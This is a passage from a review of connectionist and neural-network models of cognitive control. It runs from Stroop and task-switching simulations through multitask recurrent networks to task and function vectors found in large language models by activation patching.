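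### Whether people adapt to conflict or to repetition

The loop was meant mainly to reproduce conflict adaptation. In a 1992 flanker experiment by Gabriele Gratton and colleagues, people responded faster to a conflicting row of letters, and more slowly to a matching row, when the previous row had conflicted. The simulation reproduced both changes because, after conflict, it concentrated attention on the middle letter, which reduced both the harm from conflicting neighbours and the help from matching ones. A version of the loop also reproduced people's tendency to slow down and become more accurate after an error.

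Repeated stimuli can produce the same pattern without any change in control. In a Stroop task with only red and green, the two conflict cards are RED in green ink and GREEN in red ink. When one conflict card follows another, either the whole card repeats or both the word and the ink change. When a conflict card follows a congruent one, exactly one of the two repeats. For example, after RED in red ink, the next conflict card is either GREEN in red or RED in green. An exact repeat is easy because a person can give the last answer again. A partial repeat can be hard because the repeated feature brings back the memory of the previous card, which is now misleading. People would then respond faster to a conflict card after another conflict card than after a congruent one, even if their control never changed. They would also respond more slowly to congruent cards after conflict cards, since those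 are partial repeats too. The two-letter flanker task has the same structure.

One solution is to exclude trials on which anything repeats, which requires more than two colours. But with more colours, if half the trials are congruent, the word helps to predict the ink, the confound that Parris and colleagues described. A stricter design alternates between two pairs of colours, with red and green on odd trials and blue and yellow on even ones. Consecutive trials then share no words or inks, and within each pair a word can appear equally often in both colours. If conflict adaptation still appears in this design, neither immediate repetition nor prediction of the ink explains it.

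Kerns, Cohen and colleagues, in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, controlled for repetition in a Stroop experiment. Cingulate activity related to conflict still predicted greater prefrontal activity and adjustments in behaviour afterwards. The theory requires this sequence, and the result counts against repetition as the whole explanation. It does not establish that the cingulate caused the adjustments, which would take an intervention. Botvinick and colleagues had suggested interventions such as damaging or stimulating the cingulate in animals and looking for changes in these effects.

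The Stroop effect is smaller for words that usually appear in conflicting ink than for words in the same list that usually appear in matching ink. A general control setting carried over from previous trials cannot explain this difference, because people do not know which word is coming. Blais and colleagues showed that the 2001 model fails to reproduce the difference, and built a variant in which control operates on individual items. The variant preserves the idea of monitoring, but it makes control harder to distinguish from ordinary learning about particular words.

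### What carries over when the task changes

A task unit that stays active helps during the task but interferes when the task changes. People respond more slowly on the first trial after a change of task, and psychologists disagreed about why. Some thought the old task stays active and competes with the new one, while others thought an extra process takes time to reconfigure the mind for the new task.

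Gilbert and Shallice (2001), in *Task Switching*, built a model with lingering activity and no extra process. It extends the Stroop network to three colours. Each task unit excites its own pathway and inhibits the other pathway, and keeps 80 percent of its activation between trials. Each stimulus also forms a brief association with the task just performed, so seeing it again tends to reactivate that task.

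The model explains the odd finding that switching from ink naming to the easier task of reading can slow responses more than switching the other way. Ink naming needs more help, so its task unit receives an outside input of 15, against 6 for reading. When the instruction changes to reading, the colour task unit is still active and the word task unit is still suppressed, and the weaker input takes a long time to reverse this. When the instruction changes to ink naming, the stronger input reverses the opposite pattern quickly. The first reading trial after a switch was 273 milliseconds slower than the second, while the difference for ink naming was 123 milliseconds.

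Almost all of the switch cost disappeared after one trial, as it often does in people. Supporters of a reconfiguration process had argued that lingering activity should fade more gradually. But in the model, completing one trial of the new task is enough to leave the task units in the right state for the next.

Gilbert and Shallice also ran 1,000 versions of the model with parameters drawn at random from workable ranges. Of the 634 that were accurate enough to analyse, 98.9 percent had a switch cost, and 77.1 percent had a larger cost for reading than for naming. Switch costs therefore follow from the model's design, while the asymmetry depends more on the parameter values. When they weakened the outside input for ink naming, the asymmetry reversed. They found the same reversal in people who did a memory task at the same time. They expected the memory task to interfere most with the stronger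 input.

The model accounts less well for preparation. Given about 1.2 seconds to prepare, it has no switch cost, but some experiments have found that people still show a cost after as long as 8 seconds. Gilbert and Shallice suggest that people sometimes fail to use the time. Monsell's review, *Task switching* (2003), attributes the cost to both carry-over and time spent on reconfiguration. A later model, *An episodic model of task switching effects*, simulates switch costs with a memory of individual past trials, so the costs alone are not strong evidence for persisting task units. Something outside Gilbert and Shallice's network also still has to interpret the instruction and send the 15 or the 6.

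### Making coffee without schemas

Gilbert and Shallice gave each task its own unit. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had gone further in their 2000 model of coffee making, which used a hierarchy of units called schemas. Each schema represents a familiar sequence of actions, such as adding sugar, and a higher schema for making coffee activates the ones below it. Goal units control when activity flows down the hierarchy.

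Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, argued that routine behaviour needs no such units. They objected that modellers usually build the hierarchy by hand, which leaves its origin unexplained. They also thought that fixed units suit real routines badly. For example, a waiter may have three regular customers who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar respectively. A single schema for adding sugar cannot vary with the customer, while separate schemas do not capture how much the routines have in common.

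Botvinick and Plaut's alternative was a recurrent network, in which the hidden layer (the units between input and output) also receives its own activity from the previous step. The input describes the object the network is looking at and the object it is holding. The output is an action, such as pouring or looking at the spoon, and a simulated kitchen changes accordingly. They trained the network with backpropagation on four versions of coffee making and two of tea making, along with 267 single steps from which it learned what can be done with each object.

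In one version of the coffee task, the input is the same at four of the 37 steps, with a cup of brown coffee in view and a spoon in hand. The correct actions at these steps are to stir, to look for the sugar, to stir again after adding it, and to look for the cream. A rule that uses only the current input cannot get all four right, so the hidden layer must keep track of earlier steps. It must also retain the instruction to make coffee or tea, which is present only at the first step, for the network to follow it later.

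The network learned the tasks without any unit assigned to coffee, tea or sugar. Its hidden layer represented the immediate step and the wider task in a single pattern. When Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the recurrent activity, the network made errors like the slips of distracted people. With more noise, its errors resembled those of patients who have trouble with everyday sequences after brain damage. They contrasted this with the 2000 model, which needed different kinds of disruption to produce different errors. That model also failed to reproduce the finding that omissions make up a growing share of patients' errors as the total number of errors rises.

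Their best evidence may be a prediction about interruptions. Making coffee and making tea both include adding sugar. Midway through that step, the next few actions are the same for both tasks, so the two tasks' hidden patterns are relatively similar. Noise at that point should easily push one pattern towards the other, and the mistake should appear later, when the tasks diverge. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. As predicted, people made more slips at the next decision point when interrupted in the middle of a subtask than when interrupted at its end.

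Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with arguments and further simulations of both models. They concluded that an adequate theory needs a hierarchy of explicit schemas and goals that have a causal role in behaviour. The case for goals is strongest where people depart from a practised sequence. Someone whose goal is sweet coffee can use honey when the sugar has run out, or skip the step if the coffee is already sweet. A network trained to reproduce sequences would not obviously do either unless its training covered similar cases. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also argues that the 2004 network fails to explain goal-directed behaviour and that its training regime is implausible. In two experiments reported in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people adapted routine procedures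 to changed circumstances quite readily, and factors other than how often steps had occurred together influenced their choices.

In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that their critics had mistaken superficial implementation details for fundamental features of the theory. This defence is fair for some of the model's failures, since one network's inability to skip a step does not show that every recurrent network has the same problem. It is less convincing on flexibility, because the claim that better training would produce it has to be tested on a network trained that way.

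Both sides also failed to distinguish whether a task representation is explicit from whether it has causal effects. The 2004 network has no unit for making coffee, but the noise experiments show that its hidden pattern affects what it does next. A more specific test would copy the hidden pattern from the middle of adding sugar to tea into the same point in the coffee task. If the network then finished making tea, the pattern would be specifying the task, much as a goal unit would.

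The exchange also did not settle whether executive control needs a separate part. Botvinick and Plaut's claim concerned routine behaviour, in which the practised action is usually right, while ink naming requires people to resist the practised response. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal later tried to connect the two kinds of behaviour in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities* (2009), using a recurrent network that learns routines and has an interface to deliberate control.

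## 2005 to 2024: networks that learned control from a task signal

Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network learned its own task representation, but only for routines in which the practised action is usually right. Cohen and colleagues had modelled a conflict between habit and instruction, but they set the connections from the task units by hand. Later researchers let training determine more of the connections. They gave a network a signal for the current task, trained it, and examined what it had learned internally.

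### A prefrontal layer that learned rules

Rougier, Noelle and colleagues (2005), in *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control*, trained networks on objects that varied in five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape, each with four possible values. The networks had four tasks: naming an object's value, matching two objects, picking the smaller of two values, and picking the larger. In every task, only one dimension mattered at a time, and that dimension changed every 200 trials.

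The full version of the network had a layer of 30 units that represented the prefrontal cortex. These units excited one another, so a pattern of activity could outlast the object that produced it. A separate gating unit, which learned to predict reward, controlled when the pattern changed. An unexpected reward stabilised the current pattern. If a predicted reward did not arrive, the pattern became unstable and a new one could form. Errors after a rule change therefore cleared the old rule from the layer quickly, without slow changes to the connections.

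The comparison networks had the same number of units but lacked the gate, the separate layer or any lasting memory. All of them learned the training examples almost perfectly. The full network got about 85 percent right on objects it had not seen before in the task at hand, and the others made roughly three times as many errors. But when the full network trained on only two of the four tasks, with the same total number of trials, its errors rose more than fourfold. Breadth of training therefore mattered at least as much as the separate layer.

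The full network trained on all four tasks generalised well, and each of its prefrontal units came to represent one dimension, such as shape, and to support every value in it, such as "circle" and "square". This happened because the gate held one pattern steady while the shapes changed from trial to trial, so learning connected that pattern to all of them. The other networks tended to form a new pattern for each object and memorise combinations. Across four of the configurations, networks whose units represented dimensions more cleanly also generalised better, with a correlation of 0.97.

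A unit that supports all shapes equally meets the bias criterion, and this network learned such units. To simulate the Stroop task, Rougier and colleagues trained the network on one dimension a quarter as often as on the others, which made it weaker, like ink colour. A cue told the network which dimension to name. Conflict slowed naming on the weak dimension and had almost no effect on the strong one. Removing 30 percent of the prefrontal units after training mainly slowed colour naming, as frontal damage does in patients.

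However, the separate layer, its lasting activity and its gate were all part of the design, and training only determined what the layer represented. Good generalisation also probably does not always need such a layer. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that feedforward networks, which have no memory or gate, also form abstract representations when they learn several tasks, and then generalise reliably to new ones. The learning methods and tests differ, so this does not contradict the 2005 result, but it suggests that the plainer networks of 2005 may have failed for reasons other than the missing prefrontal layer, such as having only four tasks to learn from.

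### Twenty tasks and a cue

By 2019, neuroscientists had trained single recurrent networks of 256 units, with no prefrontal layer, on 20 laboratory tasks. The tasks included responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, and remembering its direction before responding. Each task had its own input unit to indicate which task to perform, much as a task demand unit did in 1990, but training set all the connections, including those from the input units.

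Two of the tasks resemble the Stroop task, but without a habitual response to overcome. The network received two streams of stimuli, and the cue determined which stream it had to judge. In one network that the researchers examined closely, training had produced a group of units for each stream and a third group that both tasks shared. Disabling the first stream's group ruined performance on the task that depended on it but didn't affect the other tasks, while disabling the shared group impaired performance on every decision task.

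The cues worked partly by suppression. The cue for judging the second stream inhibited the first stream's group and kept it silent. Cohen and colleagues had left this kind of inhibition out of the 1990 network as a simplification, but this network learned it during training without anyone specifying it.

Across all 20 tasks, the units of this kind of network fell into about 15 clusters, and many clusters served a process that several tasks shared. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* gives an example of why such sharing would be useful. Someone who can look towards a cue and has learned to reverse a response in another task could quickly learn to look away from the cue. The 2019 networks could combine cues in roughly this way. When researchers took the cue for responding away from a stimulus, added the cue for a delayed response and subtracted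 the cue for an immediate one, the network gave a delayed response away from the stimulus. The same arithmetic failed for tasks that involved matching two stimuli.

The number of clusters depended on whether the units' activity had an upper limit, a technical choice unrelated to the tasks. Among 256 versions of the network, most of those without the limit formed more than five clusters, while about 80 percent of those with it formed only two, the minimum the analysis allowed. Networks that mastered all 20 tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters. A network can therefore follow a task cue without visibly separate parts, at least when no strong habit opposes the cue, and a search for such parts could miss control that is spread across the network.

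### Sentences in place of a cue

A separate cue unit for each task carries no information about how to do a task the network wasn't trained on. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, replaced the cue with a written instruction. A pretrained language model turned the instruction into a vector, and a trained layer reduced the vector to 64 numbers. A recurrent network received those numbers along with the stimuli and had to produce the right response. Each network trained on 45 of the 50 tasks and then attempted the other five from the instructions alone.

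| What told the network the task | Correct on first attempt at untrained tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| GPT-2, standard size | 57% |
| Counts of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% |
| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| A hand-made code for the structure of the tasks | 88% |

The 39 percent in the first row reflects what all the tasks have in common, such as waiting for the signal to respond. SBERT, the best of the language models, had extra training on the logical relations between sentences. With instructions encoded by SBERT, the network closed most of the gap to a network given a hand-made code that described the tasks' structure explicitly. When Riveland and Pouget gave networks the stimuli for one untrained task and the instruction for another, the best networks lost the most accuracy, which confirms that they were using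 the sentences. In a harder test that held out several tasks from the same family, the SBERT network scored 71 percent, about the same as the network with the hand-made code.

Activity in the hidden units shows how the network could follow an unfamiliar instruction. One untrained task was to respond to the weaker of two stimuli in the first of two streams. The network had been trained to choose the stronger stimulus in each stream, and the weaker one in the second stream. With SBERT, changing "stronger" to "weaker" shifted the network's activity in nearly the same direction for both streams, so the new instruction produced activity close to what the task required. The network got 82 percent right. With the larger GPT-2, the shift had no such consistent direction, and the network scored 6 percent.

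Individual units also changed their behaviour with the instruction. One unit preferred a certain stimulus direction when the task was to respond towards the stimulus, and the opposite direction when the task was to respond away from it, even though the network had never trained on the second task. A task demand unit in the 1990 model could only make a pathway more or less responsive, and could not reverse what a unit represented. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because a unit that represents the direction of the response would also appear to reverse its preference, since the same response calls for opposite stimuli in the two tasks. The instruction must have changed the mapping somewhere in the network, but not necessarily in this unit.

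Riveland and Pouget had one network work out a task from feedback and describe it in words, then gave the description to a second network. The second network got 93 percent right when it had trained on all the tasks. When they instead copied over the 64 numbers that specified the task in the first network, the second got 31 percent right. A task representation of this kind has its effect only through the weights that process it. The two networks had the same design but different weights, so the numbers that specified a task in the first did not specify it in the second.

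The low score for GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 itself could follow the instructions. Riveland and Pouget froze it, compressed its last layer into one vector and gave that vector to a different network, which had to act on it. They found that most of the useful organisation in this case came from the layer of learned weights after GPT-2. The experiment tests how accessible the meaning of a sentence is in that vector, but a model could well use the same information in a less accessible form.

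### A penalty that separates habit from control

None of the multitask networks had to overcome a habit. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) reintroduced habit in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* and asked why a brain would have separate systems for habit and control. They propose that the separation helps a brain learn new tasks, because a compact summary of past behaviour is a good starting point for the next task.

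Their model has two recurrent networks of the same size with the same inputs. The control network chooses the action, and its probabilities for the possible actions are π. The habit network learns to imitate the control network, and its probabilities are π₀. Training maximises

E[R] − λ [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where R is reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. L(π₀) is the description length of the habit network, the number of bits needed to write it down. L(π | π₀) is the number of further bits needed to describe what the control network does, given what the habit network would have done.

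Moskovitz and colleagues implement the first penalty by multiplying each weight in the habit network by a random factor, with a training objective that rewards more noise. A noisy weight carries little information, so the network keeps only the simple relations that are most useful for imitation. The second penalty applies only when the control network's policy, π, departs from the habit network's, π₀. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log₂ [π(a) / π₀(a)], summed over the actions a. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink, the habit network gives "green" a probability of 0.9, and the control network gives "red" 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 9 − 0.1 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. If both networks give "red" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is zero.

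In the Stroop simulation, the input consisted of an ink colour, a word and a task cue, each with two values. Word reading made up 80 percent of the trials, and colour naming made up the rest. Repeating the word is correct on every word-reading trial and on the half of the colour-naming trials where the word matches the ink, or 90 percent of all trials. The habit network learned roughly this rule and ignored the ink and the task cue, while the control network followed the cue. The two networks diverged most when the task was to name the ink of a conflicting word. The model was also slowest on these trials, because the pull towards the habit lowered the probability that the control network gave to the right answer.

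*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the 2024 version of the work, reports a test of a model that never saw a word and a colour together during training. The model still named the ink colour of most conflicting words correctly and showed interference, as the 1990 network had after similar training. A version without the description-length penalty did significantly worse. In a navigation task with two possible goals, removing the control network made the model go to the more frequent goal regardless of the cue.

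In training, one network learned to use the task cue and the other learned to ignore it. Moskovitz and colleagues built in the rest: the cue itself, the two networks, the noise in only one of them, and the rule that the control network's choice always replaces the habit network's. The simulations show that a habit system and a control system will specialise if a designer provides both and penalises the complexity of one, but not that a single network would divide itself in this way.

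The control network also differs from a task demand unit in that it computes a complete answer by itself from the word, the ink and the cue, so it fails the bias criterion. In the 1990 model, the colour pathway could still carry its signal after the task units were removed, but too weakly. Here the habit network has stopped using ink colour at all, so there is no weak colour pathway for a bias to strengthen.

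### Gates in a small transformer

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) studied what a transformer learns when it has to control its own memory. In some theories of the brain, an input gate determines what enters working memory and where it goes, and an output gate determines which stored item affects the next response. A standard transformer has no such gates built in.

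The task involves two memory registers. Each item consists of a register, a symbol and an instruction, either "store" or "ignore". The network has to output whether the symbol matches the one currently in that register. Suppose the text stores C in register 1, then shows D for register 1 with "ignore", and then shows C for register 1 again. The answer for the last item is "same", because D never replaced C. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried, which checks whether the symbol was ever stored in that register, gets 80 percent right.

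Their transformer had two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLP layers. After training on 100,000 sequences, the version they analysed made no errors on new ones. Its first layer gathered each item's instruction, register and symbol into one position. In the second layer, the key at that position reflected the register and whether the item was to be stored, and the current item's query reflected that item's register. Attention then went mostly to the last item stored in that register. Items marked "ignore" received 0.4 percent of the second layer's attention.

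To test whether keys and queries caused this, Traylor and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They changed "store" to "ignore" in a copy of the text and transferred only the resulting keys to the original run. Attention moved away from the stored item in every case. They then changed the current item's register and transferred only the query. Attention moved to the last symbol stored in the other register, and the network compared the current symbol with that one. Changing the current symbol in the query had no effect on attention.

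The query patch therefore meets the bias criterion quite well. It carries the register, but the network still has to find the stored symbol and do the comparison. The patch controls where information comes from, which is the kind of control a written Stroop task seems to need. The analogy with an input gate is looser, because a closed gate in the brain keeps information out of working memory, whereas the ignored symbol stays in the transformer's residual stream, where another head could in principle read it.

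Transformers could also do well without the mechanism. When Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more from different random starting points, five were perfect and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 percent. Three of the five perfect ones fully passed both patching tests before training was half finished. Many of the others failed them, with scores as low as 49 percent, and may have used a different and more fragile strategy. Traylor and colleagues did not test any of the networks with more registers or new symbols, but they cite work on a similar task in which transformers learned the training data and did poorly outside its range.

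### How far the results carry over to language models

The small transformer is the most relevant of these networks because its attention heads form queries, keys and values the same way a large language model's do. It shows that ordinary training can make attention select information according to an instruction in the text.

The register task result is weaker evidence about executive control because the task has no prepotent response, as nothing in training made one register or symbol a stronger habit than another. The multitask networks also lacked a dominant habit like word reading in the Stroop task. Rougier et al. and Moskovitz et al. did give one response more practice, but they also supplied a separate layer or network to oppose it. A language model has to learn control in the same weights that hold its habits, and those habits come from a vast amount of text.

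A language model also has to find the instruction in its input. The recurrent networks received the task through inputs reserved for it, even when the task was described in sentences, as in Riveland and Pouget's work. In the register task, the instructions were ordinary tokens, but they were always the same two words in the same place. Chatbot users can phrase a request in many ways, put it before or after the material it applies to, and include text that looks like an instruction but isn't one.

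Large models have many more heads and layers, and they include the MLP layers that Traylor and colleagues left out, so they could solve the task in more ways. Even among the 20 small transformers, which differed only in their random starting points, accuracy did not reliably indicate the mechanism. If a language model names the ink colour correctly, researchers still have to patch its activations to find out whether it selects the source with queries and keys.

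## 2023 to 2026: task vectors and how long they last

In 2023, two research groups independently found that they could copy a task from one prompt to another inside a large language model. They specified the task with worked examples instead of an instruction. A model that reads "happy → sad, hot → cold, big →" will usually continue with "small", even though the prompt doesn't name the task. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning.

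### Copying the task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model's earlier layers form a representation of the task from the examples, and that its later layers apply this representation to the new word. They tested this by separating the two stages. For antonyms, the procedure goes like this:

1. Give the model some worked examples and then a dummy query, as in "happy → sad, hot → cold, early →".
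2. Save the residual stream at the final arrow after a certain layer, L. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run on a prompt that contains only a new word and an arrow, "big →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "small", the vector carried the task and not the answer to the first prompt, which asked for the opposite of "early". The dummy query has the same purpose as the two different cards in the Stroop patching experiment.

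Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model got 19 percent of antonyms right with neither examples nor the vector, 74 percent with the vector, and 80 percent with examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, task vectors preserved roughly 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models reached with examples. The models were small even for 2023, and every answer was a single token.

One task required the model to depart from its default response. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA received only a list of letters and an arrow, it gave the first letter 87 percent of the time and the last letter 3 percent of the time. With the task vector for "give the last letter", it gave the last letter every time. The 30-billion-parameter version had a stronger default, giving the first letter 96 percent of the time. The task vector increased how often it gave the last letter from 2 to 64 percent, compared with 96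 percent when it received examples. A task vector can therefore overcome a default, but not always as reliably as the examples it came from.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. In one case, the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from examples that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model followed the vector 95 percent of the time, and 77 and 78 percent of the time in two other pairs of tasks. The later layers mostly relied on the vector, even though they could have attended to the examples in the prompt.

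### Building a vector from a few heads

The residual stream at the arrow contains everything earlier layers wrote there, so a task vector does not show which components supplied the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023, final version 2024), Todd, Li and colleagues traced the task to a small set of attention heads.

They first tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added that average to the residual stream while the model processed a prompt without examples. GPT-J then gave the correct antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

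To find the heads responsible, they recorded each head's average output, ā, at the last token of correct antonym prompts. Averaging over many words removes most of what is specific to any one of them. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "happy → cold, hot → sad, big →", so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. In this shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the right answer gained:

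effect = P("small" | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P("small" | shuffled prompt).

Todd and colleagues repeated this for all 448 heads in GPT-J and averaged the effects over many tasks. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects, most of which were in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

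v = Σ ā, over the ten heads.

The same ten heads are used for every task, and only their activity differs between tasks. They therefore resemble the prefrontal layer in the 2005 model more than the task units in the 1990 model.

When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J, the model answered 48.2 percent of queries correctly without examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures count only queries the model could answer when given ten examples.

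The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the word's antonym without the vector, but did so 61.1 percent of the time with it. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J with the vector gave an antonym 52.7 percent of the time, even though only a synonym would fit the sentence. However, Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every token the model generated, so these results show that the vector can specify a task but not that its effect lasts.

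A function vector could work just by making certain answer words more likely. To test this, Todd and colleagues converted each vector into a ranking of words and rebuilt the vector from the top 100. For antonyms, the top words included "counterpart" and "negate", and the rebuilt vector scored only 4.8 percent. For capital cities, the top words were capitals, and the rebuilt vector scored 58.1 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. Much of the capitals vector's effect therefore seems to come from narrowing the range of answers, although the model still has to find the right city for each country.

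### Corrections to the 2023 picture

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that a function vector depends heavily on the format of the examples as well as on the task. For the same task, vectors from open-ended examples were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice examples, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is evidence against treating a function vector as the model's concept of the task.

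They showed the consequences with a prompt that mixed antonyms and French translations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 tended to translate the word "salty". An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples promoted French antonyms instead, and one from multiple-choice examples mostly promoted an opening bracket.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depended on the task and not on the format. They summed these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors, which promoted "sweet" whichever format they came from. But concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors, and almost none in prompts without examples. In all four models they tested, none of the five best concept heads was among the five best function-vector heads. The colour-naming unit of 1990 was independent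 of the stimulus and also had a strong causal effect, but in these models different heads had these two properties.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the attention heads behind a function vector into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. It also reports that the same head can support the answer in one task and oppose it in another. The sum of the heads' outputs can still be useful, even though the heads have different effects.

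Researchers also disagree about how abstract the vectors are. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which would make it more like a blended example than a stated rule. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue study classification tasks and distinguish heads that identify the set of possible labels from heads that favour the correct one. They argue that vectors built from the first kind work because a model without examples has not narrowed its output to the right set of labels. This resembles the 1998 version of the Stroop model, which applied attention to the set of possible responses as well as to a pathway.

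Some extracted vectors may score low because of how they were extracted. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained an arbitrary starting vector by gradient descent to make the model answer correctly, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Inserted at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5 percent over seven datasets, while the two kinds of extracted vectors scored about 37 to 38 percent. When inserted at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, the trained vectors still scored 78.4 percent, while the extracted ones scored below 3 percent.

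The trained vectors show that a network can receive a task signal in more places than the 2023 experiments suggested. They are weaker evidence about what the model does by itself, because they were created by training. Training may also produce a vector that works on only a few tasks. A vector trained on one true-or-false task scored 46 percent on another task with the same labels and nearly zero on tasks with other labels.

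### Vectors from instructions

Examples are a convenient way to study tasks, but the Stroop task begins with an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to written instructions. For each of 50 tasks, a larger model wrote many candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. The five for the antonym task included "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning".

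The difficulty was to find an equivalent of the shuffled prompt, since an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of uninformative text, each matched to the real instruction in length and in how probable the model found it:

- random strings of tokens
- fragments of Wikipedia articles, such as "The adult cattle egret"
- instructions for other tasks, such as "Change to past state"

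They kept 20 heads instead of ten, but the rest of the procedure was the same. They then added the resulting vector to a prompt with no instruction.

In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 8 percent with no instructions and 85 percent with real ones. The vector therefore restored much of the effect of an instruction, but far from all of it. In the base version of that model, the vector raised accuracy much less at the standard layer.

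The heads found with instructions were mostly different from those found with examples. The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Random selection would give an overlap of less than one head, so the sets are related. The effect of instructions was also more spread out across heads. In these four models, the average effects of the top 20 heads for examples were two to five times as large as those of the top 20 for instructions.

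Davidson and colleagues then combined heads found with examples with activity from instructions, and heads found with instructions with activity from examples. If examples and instructions used a common mechanism, both combinations should work about equally well. In most tests, the second worked better. Heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor role when the model learns from examples, while heads that matter for examples seem to contribute less when it follows instructions.

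Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which is some evidence that they carry different information. But in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of prompt do not produce a common task representation "through function vectors". They based this on the separate heads, the asymmetry and the poorer results when vectors were tested in the other format. They acknowledge that failing to find a common representation with their method does not prove that none exists.

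Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models also bears on how control is learned. Three of the base models improved substantially when they were given vectors from their own instruction-tuned versions, but the two Llama-3.2 base models did not. The three that improved could evidently use a task signal better than they could produce one. In the 1990 model's terms, tuning seems to have improved the step that turns an instruction into activity in the task units, a step the 1990 model left out.

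### A representation shared by examples and instructions

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues used a different method and did find common heads. They converted the output of individual heads into words and looked for heads whose words described the task. For antonyms, some heads gave words such as "opposite" and "reverse" rather than the antonym of the word in the prompt. The researchers call these lexical task heads.

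In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 73 percent of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions. To test whether the heads had the same function in both cases, Yang and colleagues inserted their average outputs into prompts that gave no task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from examples and from instructions about capital cities improved accuracy on capitals by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task about currencies did not. The heads' causal effect varied by task, with between 10 and 90 percent of performance recovered.

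The definition is generous, since a head counts as lexical if at least one of its ten most likely words describes the task in at least 10 percent of prompts. Even so, the patching results are evidence that examples and instructions produce a common signal. This does not contradict Davidson and colleagues, because the lexical heads are largely separate from the function-vector heads.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a weak signal explains failures. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes named the film instead of Dodge. Across tasks, the lexical heads were less active on prompts the model got wrong. Inserting the average outputs from successful prompts and scaling them up corrected some of the failures. Strengthening a weak task input has the same effect in the 1990 network.

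Language models meet the separateness criterion fairly well. The vectors can make a model perform a task on new words, so the task is at least partly separate from the content. But each task has several representations, spread over different attention heads, and the ones with the strongest effects often include the format of the prompt. Many of the monkeys' prefrontal neurons also mixed rule and content.

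### When the task vector appears

All of these experiments extracted the task representation from the end of a prompt, just before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked whether the representation was present earlier in the prompt. They studied Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using examples in the form "Q: true A: false".

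They trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the residual stream at the tokens that every prompt shares, such as "Q", "A" and the colons. They also copied the residual stream from each of these tokens to the same token in a prompt without examples, to see whether the model would then do the task.

After one complete example, the classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary could explain some of this, since a prompt about capitals contains country names, but the classifier also did well on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary. For most tasks in the copying test, however, only the colon immediately before the answer carried a vector that could transfer the task, and the other tokens had almost no effect.

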